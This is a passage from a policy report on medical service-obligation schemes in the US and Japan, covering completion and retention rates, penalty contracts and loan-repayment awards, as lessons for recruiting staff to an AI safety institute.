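The Corps had 17,419 clinicians in the field in September 2024, down from 18,335 a year earlier. The National Health Service Corps' *Building a Stronger Health Care Workforce* (2025) gives the latest figure as "more than 18,000", plus over 2,100 students and residents in training. HRSA's larger 2025 figure of "over 22,000" clinicians includes those in separate schemes such as the Nurse Corps.

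These totals follow the budget closely. In 2008, 4,600 clinicians were serving, and the Corps estimated that shortage areas needed another 27,000. In 2021 Congress provided an extra $800 million, which paid for a surge of contracts, and the number of clinicians fell as those contracts ended. Many of the people hired with the extra money then asked for one-year extensions. The Corps funds extensions before new contracts, so it had less left for recruits. In 2024 it had over 22,000 approved clinics, which was more than its number of clinicians, and many of those clinics could have used more than one clinician.

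HRSA reports high retention in shortage areas. Of the 3,571 clinicians it tracked after they finished their obligations in the 2022 fiscal year, about 81% were working in a shortage area two years later. Of the 31,029 who finished between 2012 and 2023, 82% were working in one when HRSA counted, or 87% including those who stayed in the same community after it lost its shortage status. Short-term retention was slightly higher for an earlier group, with 86% of those who finished in 2020 still in a shortage area, according to the Congressional Research Service.

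These figures count clinicians who stay in any shortage area. The annual report gives no rate for staying at the original clinic, which managers of a rural clinic would care about most. A nurse practitioner who leaves a village in Montana for a federally funded health centre in Los Angeles counts as retained, because such centres qualify automatically as shortage areas. In 2024 the country had 7,543 shortage areas for primary care alone, and 61% of Corps clinicians worked outside rural areas. The most common reasons participants gave for leaving their clinics were money and the way the clinic was run, but HRSA last surveyed them in 2019.

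The long-term figure is also oddly high. If people gradually left shortage areas, the share still there should be lower among those who finished as long ago as 2012 than among those two years out, but the two rates are almost the same. Some people probably leave and come back. Many ordinary jobs for counsellors and nurse practitioners may also be in shortage areas, so some would work there even if they had never joined the Corps. HRSA does not publish the rate for similar clinicians who never joined, so the 82% could reflect a large effect or none.

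The retention data also omit some former members. Since 2019, HRSA has located former members through their national provider numbers and other records. This avoids some of the problems of a survey, in which people who left may be less willing to reply. But the 3,571 people tracked are only a subset of those who finished. If another 1,000 had finished without being tracked, and half of them had left shortage areas, the two-year rate would be 74%, not 81%.

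The annual report also does not give a completion rate. The best source on completion rates and on who stays at the original site is still Bärnighausen and Bloom.

### What the 2009 review found

Bärnighausen and Bloom picked their 43 observational studies from 10,495 articles. Thirty-four of the studies were American, and 24 of those evaluated the Corps alone. The other nine studies came from Japan, Canada, South Africa and New Zealand.

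Fourteen of the studies gave enough information to calculate the share of participants due to serve who completed their service, covering 25 programmes. The rates ranged from 33% to 100%, with a pooled rate of 71% (95% confidence interval 60% to 80%). The pooling method assumes that the true rate differs between programmes, so 71% is an estimate for an average programme. The interval shows the uncertainty about that average, and a new scheme's rate could easily fall outside it.

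The 71% also somewhat overstates the schemes' success. It covers only people who had completed the minimum training and were available to work, so it leaves out students who took the money and failed medical school. It also includes people who were still serving, some of whom may have left later. Dividing the number of people who finished their service by the number funded would probably give a lower figure.

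Retention after the obligation ended ranged from 12% to 90%. Some studies counted only people who stayed in the same practice, while others counted anyone still in the state. Three articles reported whether participants who were still serving intended to stay, rather than actual retention.

Comparisons with health workers who had no obligation are more informative. Seven studies compared how long the two groups stayed in the *same* area. In six, participants were less likely to stay, and five of those differences were statistically significant. The seventh, of state schemes in West Virginia, found no significant difference.

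But in 11 of 13 studies, participants were more likely than non-participants to work or remain in *any* underserved area, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of those 11. Two of the 13 found that participants were significantly less likely to remain.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of comparison group. A study of who stays at a rural clinic compares participants with doctors who chose that kind of clinic without a financial incentive, presumably because they wanted to work there, so participants can easily look uncommitted. Nine of the 11 favourable studies instead looked at where doctors were working some years after medical school. Their comparison groups could include many doctors who never considered a poor or rural district, which can easily make participants look more committed.

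The limited choice of workplaces may matter too, because participants can move to a clinic that suits them better as soon as their obligation ends. Doctors whom the Corps sent to rural areas in the late 1980s felt they had few acceptable sites to choose from. If this is the main reason participants leave, a scheme could improve retention at the assigned site by giving them more choice, without raising their pay.

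Participants' opinions of the schemes support this, though the evidence is thin. In three studies of state schemes, between 71% and 90% of participants interviewed said they would definitely or probably have enrolled again. Of 183 written accounts of time in the Corps, only 20% were positive. The studies asked different questions, and people with complaints may have had more reason to write at length. Still, the schemes with satisfied participants tended to match them carefully to sites, prepare their families for the move and provide mentors once they arrived.

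The review left out military schemes because armed forces have more control over their members than civilian institutions have over citizens, and a military doctor cannot simply resign and pay a bill. It also left out incentives for research posts, on the grounds that health workers who do research have very different motives from those who treat patients. An AI safety institute wants to hire research scientists as well as engineers, so the average completion rate of 71% excludes the closest medical equivalent of some of the institute's staff.

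### Early and late commitment in state schemes

American states run their own schemes, with rules that vary far more than the Corps'. Some schemes receive federal grants through the Corps, and states normally have to match the money. These schemes can cover professions that the main federal scheme excludes, such as pharmacists and registered nurses, and can require more than two years of service. Others operate independently and offer scholarships, loans or direct payments.

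Pathman and colleagues used that variety to compare types of state scheme, in a study that Bärnighausen and Bloom summarise. Completion rates were significantly lower for scholarships and loans that committed students to serve than for loan repayment and direct payments, which commit people after training. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern. Award size is unlikely to explain the difference, because average awards did not differ significantly between the types Pathman and colleagues compared.

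Timing is a better explanation. Students sign years before they start work, and during training some are drawn to a specialty that needs equipment rural clinics don't have. Qualified doctors who sign loan repayment contracts have already chosen a specialty, and they have less time to change their minds because the contracts typically last two years and start immediately.

The same facts make the late schemes' advantage hard to interpret. Suppose that 65 of 100 scholars serve, and 40 of those 65 would have worked elsewhere without the scholarship. Of 100 people on loan repayment, 95 serve, but only 20 of those 95 would have worked elsewhere without it. The scholarship then has a much lower completion rate but brings in twice as many people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could just as well favour loan repayment.

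Forbidding participants to buy their way out of service may not fix the problem of early commitment. Of the 25 programmes in the pooled analysis, the 21 that allowed buyouts had an average completion rate of 67%, compared with 84% for the four that did not. Bärnighausen and Bloom report that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.65), and suggest that people who have decided not to serve will leave whatever the contract allows.

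That reading may be too pessimistic about strict contracts. The confidence intervals for completion barely overlap, at 55% to 79% with a buyout and 73% to 92% without. A rough test based on these intervals gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would normally count as significant. Four programmes are too few to prove much, and they may have differed from the others in many ways besides the buyout. But the data are compatible with removing the buyout raising completion by a useful amount.

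Strict terms could also deter applicants, which the completion rate would not show. A sponsor would need to compare the number and quality of applicants under different terms, as well as what participants did afterwards.

### Did the schemes cause anyone to move?

Bärnighausen and Bloom concluded that the schemes had placed many health workers in underserved areas. But they also concluded that the evidence did not show the schemes had increased the supply of workers there, because selection effects could explain why participants and non-participants worked in different places.

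Adjusting for other differences helps only if researchers measure the right ones. Of the 17 studies that compared participants with non-participants, 11 made some adjustment. Eight of these adjusted for sex and five for ethnicity. Only two adjusted for whether a doctor had strongly wanted to work in an underserved area before starting medical school, though this is much more likely to bias the comparison than sex or ethnicity.

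Four studies in all took some account of the doctors' earlier preferences or something closely related, such as a liking for small communities. Two found that Corps doctors were less likely than others to remain where they had started, and the other two found them more likely to work in some underserved area. The weaker studies show the same pattern, which makes it somewhat more likely that the schemes change where people work. A student's stated interest is still a crude measure, because two people who both say they are strongly interested may differ greatly in how low a salary they would accept.

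One researcher tried to account for doctors' unmeasured preferences. The method requires a factor that influences whether a doctor joins the Corps but has no other connection to where that doctor ends up working. The researcher used features of the medical school, including its tuition and the share of its past graduates who had gone into primary care. A second study by the same researcher used these features to estimate that underserved areas would lose 10% to 11% of their doctors if the Corps disappeared.

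The review's most concrete estimate of the Corps' effect depends on the doubtful assumption that a school's record of training family doctors is related to where its graduates work only through the Corps. Students who already want to practise in poor districts are likely to choose such schools, so the method would count the effect of their existing preferences as an effect of the Corps.

Other studies looked at whole places instead of individual doctors. Two examined a scheme that began in northern Ontario in 1969. The first covered 1966 to 1972 and found that the number of doctors grew faster in the north after the scheme began, while the growth rate in the province as a whole did not change. This is reasonably good evidence of an effect, since anything that influenced all of Ontario should have changed both rates. The second covered 1956 to 1986 and found that the north had gained doctors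 because the whole province had, and that the gap in doctors per person had not narrowed.

Both studies could be right if the scheme brought a burst of recruits in its first three years and then stopped making a difference. But neither study accounted for other changes over the period, and the second used county-level data to judge a scheme aimed at particular communities within those counties.

Pathman and colleagues also tested whether Corps clinicians drive other doctors away. They found that in the 1980s and 1990s, rural counties with Corps clinicians gained more non-Corps primary care doctors, relative to population, than counties without them, after adjusting for demographic and economic differences. This fits the idea that new arrivals make a post more bearable for their colleagues, but Corps clinicians may also have gone to counties that were already becoming more attractive. Another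 study found that, among underserved communities, the poorer and less healthy ones were less likely to get any doctor with a service obligation.

Only one study tested for an effect on health. It compared death rates 15 years apart in underserved communities with different numbers of obligated doctors and found no clear relationship. Death rates depend on so much besides the local doctor that this result is weak evidence either way.

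SUPPORT Summaries' *Which interventions increase the recruitment and retention of health workers* (2011) rated the evidence from the 43 studies as "low quality" because all of them were observational. It also included a separate review by Grobler and colleagues, which covered any method of attracting health workers to underserved areas, such as choosing rural students, training them in rural clinics or paying them. That review accepted only trials and the stronger kinds of before-and-after study, and found no eligible studies. The 2011 assessment largely agrees with the 2009 verdict but doesn't independently confirm it, because its financial evidence came from the same 43 studies.

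Researchers could use the Corps' rules to get better evidence without a randomized trial. The Corps receives more applications for loan repayment than it can fund, and the shortage score of the applicant's clinic helps decide who gets the money. Where the budget runs out at a certain score, researchers could compare applicants whose clinics scored just above and just below that cutoff. Both groups had student debt and had taken or accepted jobs in shortage areas. If the unfunded applicants took up those jobs anyway and stayed as long, the award made little difference to whether applicants served or for how long. The comparison would miss anyone who sought a job in a shortage area only because the scheme existed, but it would show how much of the money goes to people who would have served without it.

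## Long obligations for doctors in Japan and the US military

The National Health Service Corps mostly signs up qualified clinicians for two or three years at a time. Japan's prefectures and the US armed forces recruit students, before or during medical school, and bind them for much longer. A Japanese doctor in one of these schemes typically owes nine years of work after graduating, and a US military surgeon can easily spend as long in the military. In the American state schemes, people who committed as students were less likely to serve than those who committed after qualifying. Japan's students commit even earlier, yet few of them break their contracts.

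### Jichi Medical University's contract

Japan's 47 prefectures and the national government founded Jichi Medical University in 1972 to train doctors for rural areas. It admits two or three students a year from each prefecture. Every student borrows the entrance fee and tuition, according to the admissions guide from Univpress. The university cancels the debt once the graduate has worked as a doctor in their home prefecture for one and a half times as long as they borrowed, so six years of borrowing requires nine years of work.

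Only part of that time is rural service. *Education policies to increase rural physicians in Japan* (Matsumoto, Matsuyama and colleagues, 2021) describes two years of postgraduate training and about five years in rural posts. In one version, set out in Aichi Prefecture's *Partial Revision of the Career Programme for Jichi Medical University Graduates*, doctors complete basic training, work in a remote area, return to a larger hospital for specialist training and then go back to a remote area. In 2021 Aichi had 19 Jichi graduates in remote posts, seven of whom had finished their obligation and stayed on.

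A graduate who breaks the contract must repay about ¥23 million ($219,000 at the exchange rate Matsumoto and colleagues used). That is a large sum for a young doctor, but less than the full cost of their education.

### Quotas at other medical schools

In 2008 the government let other medical schools expand to take students who intended to practise in particular regions. These regional quotas grew from 5.2% of medical students that year to 18.2% in 2020, according to *Does regional quota status affect the performance of undergraduate medical students*. They are still spreading. Keio University (2024) agreed to take one student a year from 2026 who will receive a loan covering six years of tuition in return for working in Tochigi Prefecture.

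A typical quota accepts only residents of the prefecture and has its own admissions process. Most quotas come with a prefectural scholarship and an obligation to work in the prefecture for nine years. More than half of the doctors under this obligation must spend three or four of those years in rural municipalities. About a fifth of quota places carry no scholarship, and their graduates have only a moral duty to serve. Prefectures also offer "scholarship alone" contracts, usually on the same financial terms, to students who entered medical school through regular admissions.

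The rules for regional quotas used to vary widely between universities. In 2021 the health ministry defined a regional quota place as one that is filled through a separate selection process and requires the student to work in the prefecture for at least nine years from graduation, whether or not they receive a scholarship, according to the Association of Japanese Medical Colleges' *Survey Report on Regional Quota Admission and Community Medical Support Centres* (2024).

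The value of the loans still differs greatly. Hyogo Prefecture (2025) lends ¥11.5 million to a student at Kobe University and ¥44.8 million to one at the private Hyogo Medical University, and both owe nine years of service. That is about ¥1.3 million per year of service for the Kobe student and about ¥5 million for the Hyogo Medical student. Most of the difference goes on tuition, so the Hyogo Medical student is not necessarily better off, but would have to repay much more if they left.

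### How many serve, and where

Matsumoto and colleagues followed doctors who qualified between 2014 and 2019 and compared four kinds of programme. They identified who had left using Jichi's records and annual reports from nearly all the prefectures. They used the 2018 national physician census to see where doctors worked, and compared them with all doctors the same number of years after graduation.

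The table shows both results. "Thinly populated" means the least densely populated municipalities that together employ a fifth of the country's junior doctors. "Outside major cities" excludes Tokyo's central wards and the larger cities with special legal status.

| Programme | Had not bought out five years after graduation | In thinly populated areas, fifth year | Outside major cities, fifth year |
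|---|---|---|---|
| Jichi | 98% | 84% | 89% |
| Quota with scholarship | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| Scholarship alone | 81% | 53% | 62% |
| Quota alone | No contract | 53% | 45% |
| All doctors | – | 21% | 43% |

All three contracts did better than the pooled 71% that Bärnighausen and Bloom found, but the figures aren't quite comparable because the Japanese doctors were only five years into a nine-year obligation, and some of those still serving will leave. Even so, with 98% at Jichi, a large number of defaults is unlikely unless they come very late.

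The location figures are less reliable. Only 35% to 40% of the doctors in the other three programmes joined the part of the study that tracked workplaces, and the fifth-year groups have between 49 and 107 people. The response rate was unrelated to a prefecture's population density, which makes bias less likely but does not rule it out.

The contracts tie doctors to a prefecture as well as to rural posts. In the first year after graduation, before any rural service began, 41% of Jichi graduates worked in thinly populated areas, twice the share among all new doctors. Many were probably training in the main hospitals of sparsely populated prefectures. The rise from 41% to 84% in the fifth year is therefore a better guide to what the rural postings add, although the two figures come from different graduating classes.

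### How much selection explains

Jichi and the quota programs admit students with local roots, who might have stayed even without a contract. But Jichi selects by prefecture, so a student from a prefectural capital can qualify as easily as one from a mountain village.

Comparing quota doctors who had scholarships with doctors who had only the scholarship helps to separate the effect of selection from that of the contract. Both groups usually received the same loan and owed the same years of work. After five years, 19% of the scholarship-only doctors had bought their way out, against 10% of the quota doctors. The price of leaving was about the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. The quota doctors had usually grown up in the prefecture, accepted the obligation before they won a university place and received some extra teaching on rural practice. Selection and preparation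 together may have roughly halved the rate of buyouts.

Quota doctors without scholarships have nothing to repay, so their choices show the effect of selection without a financial penalty. Across all five years, 36% of them worked in thinly populated areas, compared with 20% of all doctors. But 41% worked outside major cities, about the same as the 40% of all doctors. One possible explanation is that many worked in regional cities whose boundaries include a lot of countryside. If so, selection kept doctors in their region without sending many to small towns.

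Local selection therefore seems to make people more willing to honour a contract, but the contract is still a large part of the reason they go to a rural clinic. The study did not record how much each student wanted a rural career before applying, so it cannot show how many would have gone without a contract.

Jichi also differs from the quotas in what happens after admission. Its students all live in dormitories and have the same obligation, whereas most of a quota student's classmates are free to work where they like. Matsumoto and colleagues think this helps Jichi students stay motivated. They also found that Jichi graduates had the highest pass rate on the national licensing examination, followed by quota doctors with scholarships. Choosing students partly for their willingness to serve did not produce weaker doctors, at least by that measure.

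### After nine years

*A Contract-based System for Physician Practice in Their Home Region in Japan* (Watanabe, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) covers Jichi graduates from 1978 to 2021. Of the 3,511 who had passed the nine-year mark by 2021, 71% were practising in their home prefecture, almost the same share as in 2011 (72%).

Far fewer stayed where doctors were scarcest. After initial training, 25% of graduates under obligation worked in municipalities that the government classes as short of doctors, compared with 12% of those past their obligation. Some of those who left for other prefectures may have gone for specialist training, which tends to draw Japanese doctors to cities.

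The study also reports that 97% of graduates served in their home prefecture during the obligation. But in each of the three survey years, the number of graduates counted as not serving equals the number with missing workplace data, so the 97% may be only the share whose workplace the alumni association knew. The 98% from Matsumoto and colleagues is better evidence that almost everyone keeps to the contract, because it is based on who had bought out.

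Watanabe and colleagues had no comparison group, but an earlier follow-up cited by Matsumoto and colleagues did. It found that Jichi graduates were 13 times as likely as other doctors to work in rural areas during their obligation and four times as likely afterwards. The drop suggests that many graduates work in rural areas only because of the contract. The remaining fourfold difference could come from the students Jichi selects, the habits and friendships they form during nine years of service, or both.

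Retention also varies widely under the same contract. *Post-obligation physician retention among Jichi Medical University graduates in Okinawa prefecture, Japan* (Oyama, Kawazuma and colleagues, 2026) compared eight prefectures in the south-west, using graduates at least ten years out of medical school. The share still working in the prefecture was 84% in Okinawa, a chain of islands about 600 kilometres from the Kyushu mainland, and 44% in Saga.

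Okinawa gives its island doctors unusual support. A large hospital on the main island supervises them and visits every quarter, and a separate service supplies about 200 days of substitute cover a year so they can take time off. Oyama and colleagues suggest that this support and a strong regional identity may explain the difference, but did not test either idea. Distance may also contribute. Doctors in Saga can change employers without moving far because it borders Fukuoka, a much more populous prefecture with many hospitals, while Okinawan doctors have to leave the islands to work in another prefecture.

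The newer quotas don't yet offer a long record of what happens after year nine, because their first entrants graduated only around 2014.

### The dispute over penalties

Some critics consider the contracts unfair. In *Negative Aspects of the Regional Quota System in Japan*, Yamamoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2019) argued that a considerable number of doctors and students were repaying their loans to get out of the contracts, partly because nine years is so long, and that some medical schools could not fill their quota places. The later figure of 90% still under contract suggests the first complaint was somewhat overstated, though one in ten still matters to a small prefecture. A study of applicants in Okinawa, *Exploring Medical Students' Motivations to Apply for the Regional Quota Admission System*, notes that some do not fully understand what they are agreeing to.

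The argument reached court in Yamanashi, a prefecture west of Tokyo. Yamanashi lent quota students ¥130,000 a month at 10% annual interest. Anyone who left early had to repay the full loan at once, plus a penalty of up to ¥8.4 million that fell by ¥936,000 for each year served. Marriage, caring for relatives and bringing up children were not valid reasons to leave. Applicants also signed a pledge acknowledging that repaying the loan would not end their duty to work, and that the authorities might inform their old high school if they broke their commitment.

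A consumer organisation sued to stop the penalty. The prefecture replied that each departure cost it at least ¥7.5 million a year, the subsidy it would need to pay for a replacement doctor. It added that applicants could study the terms in advance and received a very favourable loan.

The Kofu District Court sided with the consumer group in a judgment published by the Courts of Japan. It treated the newly qualified doctors as consumers because they had signed a standard form they could not negotiate and knew less about the medical world than the prefecture did. It was not persuaded that every doctor who left had to be replaced, or that the prefecture had to find replacements through the subsidy. The court held that repayment with interest covered the loss and that the additional penalty unfairly restricted the doctors' freedom to choose their work. No other local government had imposed such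 a penalty on top of repayment.

Yamanashi appealed, then withdrew the appeal in July 2026, a day after its assembly changed the loan rules, according to Yamanashi Prefecture's *On the Withdrawal of the Appeal in the Penalty Injunction Suit* (2026). The prefecture's provisional terms for 2027 contain no separate penalty, but they raise the loan for students at public universities to ¥200,000 a month and keep the 10% interest, which continues to build up while the doctor is serving.

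The table below shows the estimated total, in millions of yen, that a doctor who borrowed for six years would owe on leaving. It assumes simple interest.

| Years served | Old loan with penalty | Old loan without penalty | 2027 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| 6 | 20.6 | 17.8 | 27.4 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 30.2 |

Under the old contract, the interest rose each year by as much as the penalty fell, so the cost of leaving never changed. Under the new one, leaving costs slightly less at first, but it becomes more expensive than under the old contract during the second year of service. Although the prefecture lost the case, most of its doctors will have a stronger financial reason to stay, and the prefecture will lend each of them ¥5 million more.

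This is the reverse of the National Health Service Corps, where the amount owed falls as people serve. A Yamanashi doctor who leaves on the first day pays about ¥2.1 million for each year not served. After six years, leaving costs ¥9.1 million for each remaining year, and hardly anyone would gain by doing so.

Even plain repayment may be unenforceable in Japan if the lender is also the employer. The labour research institute JILPT describes a case in which a hospital lent a nurse the cost of nursing school and demanded it back when the nurse resigned. The court rejected the claim because the debt unduly restricted the nurse's freedom to leave. Jichi's loan scheme has also led to litigation, according to a column in Nikkan Gendai (2026), a Tokyo tabloid.

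### The US military's scholarship and medical school

Congress created the American military's two main sources of doctors in 1972, the year Jichi opened. The Health Professions Scholarship Program pays tuition, fees and a monthly stipend at a civilian medical school. The student becomes a reserve officer and generally owes a year of active duty for each year of support. The other source is the military's own medical school, the Uniformed Services University in Maryland. It charges no tuition and pays students a junior officer's salary, but they owe at least seven years of active duty.

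Doctors don't start working off either obligation until they finish training. A residency in a military hospital creates another obligation, roughly one year of service for each year of residency after the first. Doctors can usually serve this obligation at the same time as the one from medical school, so they owe whichever is longer. The table shows how this works for someone who goes straight into a military residency after four years of medical school.

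| Route and length of residency | Owed after residency | Total active duty after medical school |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship, 3 years (family medicine) | 4 years | 7 years |
| Scholarship, 5 years (general surgery) | 4 years | 9 years |
| Scholarship, 7 years (neurosurgery) | 6 years | 13 years |
| Military school, 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Military school, 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |

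Some scholarship recipients shorten their time in the military by working as general medical officers after their first year of training. Those years count toward their obligation, so they can complete it, leave and train as specialists in civilian hospitals. The armed forces then get four years of work from a doctor with little specialist skill and don't benefit from the doctor's later specialist training.

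If a military doctor fails to meet the terms, the service decides whether they must repay the money or serve in another role, so doctors cannot choose a buyout. The service also decides where doctors work, and an officer who refuses to report for duty commits a crime, whereas nobody can order a National Health Service Corps doctor back to a rural clinic.

### Military pay, shortages and departures

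The pay gap matters most once the obligation ends. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared military doctors' and dentists' cash pay with civilian pay in 27 specialties. In 21 of them, maximum military cash pay was below the civilian median at every rank from captain to colonel. Basic military pay depends on rank and length of service, and the extra payments for specialists make up only part of the difference, so the gap tends to be widest in highly paid fields such as orthopaedic surgery. The comparison leaves out pensions and free education, which are worth a lot but hard to value.

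The US military's legal control over its doctors has not prevented shortages. In 2018 the GAO reported that all three military medical services had too few doctors in some specialties between 2011 and 2015, including some needed in wartime. One reason is the delay between recruitment and service. A student who signs up in the first year of medical school will not be a qualified general surgeon for nine years.

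It is harder to establish how many doctors leave as soon as they can. In 2020 the GAO criticised the Defense Department for not consistently collecting data on retention, the cost of replacing a doctor, and civilian wages, which it would need to judge whether its incentives work. A 1995 GAO study found that graduates of the military medical school cost more than scholarship recipients but were likely to serve much longer. Selection probably explains some of the longer service, since students who choose a military school over a civilian one are presumably keener on a military career.

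The pension may explain some of the rest. Officers qualify for a lifetime pension after 20 years of service. Suppose it is worth $1 million to a doctor who would gain a net $120,000 a year by leaving. A family doctor who took the scholarship finishes her obligation after seven years. Staying another 13 years to qualify would cost her $1.56 million, more than the pension is worth, so she leaves. A surgeon from the military school finishes his obligation after 12 years. Staying another eight would cost him $960,000, less than the pension is worth, so he stays. This example uses hypothetical numbers and ignores tax and interest, but it shows how a long obligation can keep people until a career benefit is close enough to make them stay by choice.

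The services also offer retention bonuses to doctors who have completed their training. A bonus typically requires two to six more years of service, and the yearly payment is higher for longer commitments and for specialties with greater shortages. It is in effect a new service obligation, offered to someone whose skills and outside options the employer now knows. The bonuses improve retention most among doctors like the family physician above, who have many years to go before a pension. A surgeon with 16 years of service would probably have stayed without the bonus but receives it anyway.

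### What a civilian agency could copy

The power to order staff to a posting is the one feature a civilian body cannot reproduce. Such a body can put a transfer clause in a contract, but its staff can resign. The military's shortages suggest that even this power mostly delays departures and doesn't solve the underlying problem of pay.

Civilian agencies can impose financial penalties, but how much they can charge depends on the country. American law allows the National Health Service Corps its triple charge, whereas the Japanese court struck down a penalty smaller than the loan itself. An agency that wants to give staff a strong financial reason to stay without a punitive clause could copy Yamanashi's new contract and let interest accumulate during service, but applicants who understood the terms might well hesitate to sign. Quota doctors and doctors with scholarships alone also defaulted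 at quite different rates, even though they faced similar bills.

Local ties help a prefecture because the job is where the student grew up. A national agency has no equivalent pool of recruits, and local ties would do little to stop a software engineer from taking a better-paid job in the same city. The agency could copy other parts of the Japanese approach, such as selecting people who already want the work, training them in groups that all face the same obligation, and giving isolated staff regular supervision and cover. These measures make the work more attractive and don't have to be enforced in court.

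A guaranteed career is probably the most useful feature to copy. Hyogo makes its graduates prefectural employees and gives them a planned course of training, and the US military offers residencies, promotion and a pension. A civilian agency could promise each scholar a funded post, further training and the prospect of a permanent job. A pension that pays out after 20 years would be little incentive for someone who owes only three or four years of service, so the rewards would have to come sooner.

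## Loan repayment for underpaid specialties, public health and medical research

Most of the schemes described so far pay people to work in places that struggle to attract doctors. Others support work that pays too little wherever it is done, such as treating infectious diseases, tracking outbreaks and doing medical research. These schemes are the closest medical parallel to testing AI for a government, because an AI institute in London or Washington is in a city where people are willing to work, but the people it wants can earn far more in other jobs there.

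### Unfilled training posts

After general training in internal medicine, an American doctor can take a fellowship, which is a few more years of supervised work in one specialty. A national system matches applicants with programmes. For fellowships starting in 2026, infectious disease programmes offered 447 positions but only 319 people applied, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Infectious disease fellowships see decline in applicants, filled spots*. The two American infectious disease societies, IDSA and PIDS (2025), reported that 272 doctors matched in adult infectious disease and 44 in the paediatric branch. More than half of the programmes did not fill all their positions.

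Gastroenterology recruits from the same pool of doctors and trains them for a year longer, yet it filled almost every place, according to *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match* (Becker's ASC Review). The table compares both with the whole December match for medical and paediatric specialties, using totals from *Medicine and Pediatric Specialties* (2025) by the NRMP, which runs the match.

| Fellowships starting in 2026 | Positions offered | Positions filled | Share filled |
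|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterology | 759 | 755 | 99% |
| All medical and paediatric specialties | 9,950 | 8,526 | 86% |
| Adult infectious disease | 447 | 272 | 61% |

Infectious disease had under 5% of the positions but 12% of the vacancies. Across the full year's matches, 75 subspecialties filled at least three-quarters of their places, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *2026 Match hits historic high*. Infectious disease filled well under three-quarters.

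The December match also left 2,314 applicants without a fellowship while 1,424 positions stayed empty. Some of those applicants were probably too weak for any programme. Others must have preferred no fellowship to one in an unpopular field, since a doctor with general training can earn a good living in a hospital.

Pay is the usual explanation. In a request to Congress for funding, NACCHO, which represents local health departments, described infectious disease doctors as among the lowest paid in medicine and called student debt a key barrier to entering the field. *The association between physician salary and competitiveness of that specialty*, subtitled "money still matters", offers more neutral support. It is the fourth in a series of studies since 1989 that compare what specialties pay with how popular they are among American medical graduates. Well-paid specialties also differ from the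 rest in other ways, including prestige and the kind of work, so the association does not prove that salary alone attracts applicants.

Debt alone cannot explain why one specialty fills and another does not. American medical students owed about $200,000 on graduation in 2023, and there is no obvious reason for a future gastroenterologist to owe less than a future infectious disease specialist, but the gastroenterologist can pay the debt off much sooner.

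Geriatricians and many paediatric subspecialists train for longer than their generalist colleagues but often earn no more. Preventive medicine, whose doctors often work for governments, is also among the lowest-paid specialties.

### What an award is worth over a career

The largest award Congress has authorised for this kind of shortage is $50,000 a year for three years, or $150,000. To see how much difference that would make, suppose a doctor finishes general training at 30 and retires at 63. Suppose also that fellows earn $80,000 a year, infectious disease specialists $280,000, general hospital doctors $300,000 and gastroenterologists $500,000. These are round numbers in the range American salary surveys report, and the sums below leave out tax and pay rises.

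| Career | Years as a fellow | Total pay to age 63 | Extra pay compared with infectious disease | Share of that gap a $150,000 award covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 2 | $8.8 million | – | – |
| General hospital doctor | 0 | $9.9 million | $1.1 million | 14% |
| Gastroenterology | 3 | $15.2 million | $6.4 million | 2% |

Discounting future earnings at 3% a year changes little. The gap with gastroenterology is then about $3.8 million, and the award covers less than 4% of it.

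The signing rule from the first section, B > T × (g − m), compares an award with the cost of the years owed. Here the obligation lasts three years, but the lower pay lasts for the rest of the doctor's career, because switching to gastroenterology later would require another three years as a fellow. A doctor who could enter either specialty would choose infectious disease without an award only if she valued the work at about $206,000 a year more than gastroenterology. The award lowers that figure to about $202,000. Very few doctors can have preferences between those numbers.

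The award is more likely to attract doctors who would otherwise work in general hospital medicine. For them the threshold falls from about $34,000 a year to $29,000, and more people are likely to be near it. They are also probably the more realistic target, since gastroenterology had only four spare places.

Unlike a doctor changing specialty, a software engineer who tests AI models for three years can return to industry without retraining, so the cost of serving is much closer to the pay gap for those three years alone.

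### Three federal schemes and their funding

Congress has created loan repayment schemes for children's specialists, for infectious disease and biodefence, and for public health departments. Only the children's scheme is known to have received money.

The Pediatric Specialty Loan Repayment Program began in June 2023 with $15 million, according to Nashville Medical News' *HHS Announces $15 Million Loan Repayment Program* (2023). It is open to paediatric subspecialists, children's surgeons and people who treat children's mental health or addiction. HRSA, the agency that also runs the National Health Service Corps, pays each of them up to $100,000, less tax, for three years of full-time work. If everyone received the maximum, the budget would fund 150 people.

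Participants must work in a shortage area or with an underserved population, so the scheme targets places as well as specialties. But HRSA also counts time spent in a residency or fellowship at an approved facility toward the obligation. A doctor could complete the whole obligation during a three-year fellowship and owe no further service by the time she qualifies. That makes sense if the aim is to fill fellowships, because doctors get the money when they are poorest and most tempted to stop training, but it does much less for a clinic that needs a qualified specialist.

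AAMC's *Pediatric Specialty Loan Repayment Program*, a listing for medical students, lists the 2024 round as closed and shows no later round. The first recipients would have finished their three years only around autumn 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether they stayed.

The other two schemes come from a spending law that Congress passed in December 2022. The Public Health Workforce Loan Repayment Program would pay people who work for state, local or tribal health departments up to $50,000 a year for three years, and would cover the tax on the money, according to ASCP's *Massive Spending Bill Revamps Student Loan Repayment Offerings* (2023). Applicants would have to be in their last semester or have graduated within the past ten years. These terms are generous for public health, where many staff are not doctors and have much smaller outside offers than doctors do. An epidemiologist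 who could earn $40,000 a year more at a drug company would come out $10,000 a year ahead by signing, if she received the full $50,000.

The same law created the Bio-Preparedness Workforce Pilot Program for clinicians in infectious disease and emergency preparedness. It too targeted underserved communities and shortage areas. That restriction could exclude many infectious disease doctors, because patients with complicated infections tend to be treated in large teaching hospitals. The U.S. Code directs the health secretary to set up the pilot "as appropriate", which leaves the government some discretion.

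Neither scheme came with funding. In October 2024 SOPHE (2024), a society of public health educators, was still describing what the public health programme would do "if funded". In May 2025, members of Congress sent the appropriations committee a letter asking it to fund both schemes (Office of Rep. Crow, 2025). NACCHO had estimated that the public health programme would cost $100 million, enough for up to 2,000 people at $50,000 each, which is one year at the maximum rate.

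For more than two years, federal law provided for an award of up to $150,000 that nobody could apply for. An unavailable award cannot change anyone's career, and it may make students more sceptical of future offers.

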